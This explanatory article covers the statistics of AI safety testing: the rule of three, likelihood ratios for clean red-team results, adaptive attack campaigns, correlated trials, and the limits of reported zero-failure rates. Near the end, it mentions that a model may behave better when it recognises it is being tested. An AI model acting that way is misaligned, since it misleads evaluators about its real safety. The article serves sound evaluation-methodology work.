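If a chatbot fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a clinical trial without a serious side effect does not show that the drug can never cause one.

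The table applies the rule to the three ways of splitting 10,000 calls, assuming that no conversation fails.

| Clean result | Direct 95% bound | Bound on fifty-turn risk with no assumption about later turns | Bound on fifty-turn risk if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 single prompts | 0.03% at turn one | None | 1.5% |
| 1,000 ten-turn conversations | 0.3% by turn ten | None | 1.5% |
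| 200 fifty-turn conversations | 1.5% by turn fifty | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The bound of 0.03% is one-fiftieth of the bound of 1.5%, but it covers only the first turn. The last column is safe to use only if the hazard is constant. If the constructed chatbot with the rising hazard passed all 10,000 single prompts, a tester who assumed a constant hazard would put its fifty-turn risk at no more than 1.5%, but the true figure is 22.6%.

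Requiring a clean result can also fail a chatbot that is safe enough. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean trials. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes all 299 only 22% of the time. The tester could plan from the start to allow one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same bound. But extending a planned 299-trial test to 473 after seeing one failure is a form of repeated checking. It raises the chance of passing a chatbot that fails 1% of the time from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

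The rule of three also requires independent trials. If the 200 fifty-turn conversations are ten attempts at each of 20 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario always end the same way, the tester has only 20 independent trials and the bound is 14% instead of 1.5%. If the judge catches only half of the failed conversations, 200 clean results bound the true failure rate at 3%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for both missed failures and false alarms when setting the pass mark.

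Published results often lack the details needed for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks that the model had tried up to 30 times each. Neither count can be used directly as n in the rule of three. When a rate of 0% is reported without the number of trials, there may still have been failures, since 0.4% also rounds to 0%.

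### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that fits a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks instead how far the result should shift belief between an unacceptable rate and an acceptable one. Kaur calls the largest shift that one result can produce within a fixed budget the "evidential ceiling" of a test. For n clean prompts, the shift is the likelihood ratio

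[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ,

where p₁ is the unacceptable rate and p₀ the acceptable one. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, to compare failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If all 520 are clean, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.07 and reduces an even chance to 7%. Clean results can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. To shift the odds tenfold towards a rate half as high, a tester needs 458 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

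The same limits apply to the number of long conversations. A clean result from 200 fifty-turn conversations is strong evidence for a risk of 2.5% per conversation over one of 5%, because it is only 0.006 times as likely at 5% as at 2.5%. It is weak evidence for 0.25% over 0.5%, where the ratio is 0.61.

Evaluators can also get more evidence from each trial by using attacks that work much better on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with campaigns, in which an attacker makes many attempts and adapts each one to the one before. Because the messages in a campaign are not independent, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it uses a hundred messages. The table gives the likelihood ratio when the procedure finds no failure.

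| Procedure | Success rate on an unsafe model | Success rate on a safe model | Number of trials | Likelihood ratio if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 |
| Campaign that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Campaign that barely separates them | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| Campaign that does not separate them | 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 |

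The three campaigns have the same ASR against an unsafe model, but one failed run of the first is better evidence of safety than five failed runs of the second. To judge how much evidence a failed attack provides, an evaluator therefore has to know both its ASR against an unsafe model and how often it works on an acceptably safe one.

Kaur's success rates are illustrative and do not come from any real attack. An evaluator could measure the first rate by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the weakness. The second is harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be safe. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, both measurements could overstate the value of a clean result.

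The calculations also assume approximately independent trials. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten variants with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The prompts may not represent real use either. Kaur found that prompts in two safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. But those queries were mostly ordinary requests, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

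Kaur's argument gives a clear reason to use long conversations when the danger may come late. Over fifty turns, the constructed chatbot with the rising hazard has a 22.6% risk of failure, while one whose hazard stays at 0.02% has a 1.0% risk. No number of single prompts can distinguish them, because both fail 0.02% of the time at turn one. Twelve clean fifty-turn conversations, which use 600 calls, would be 19 times as likely with the safer chatbot.
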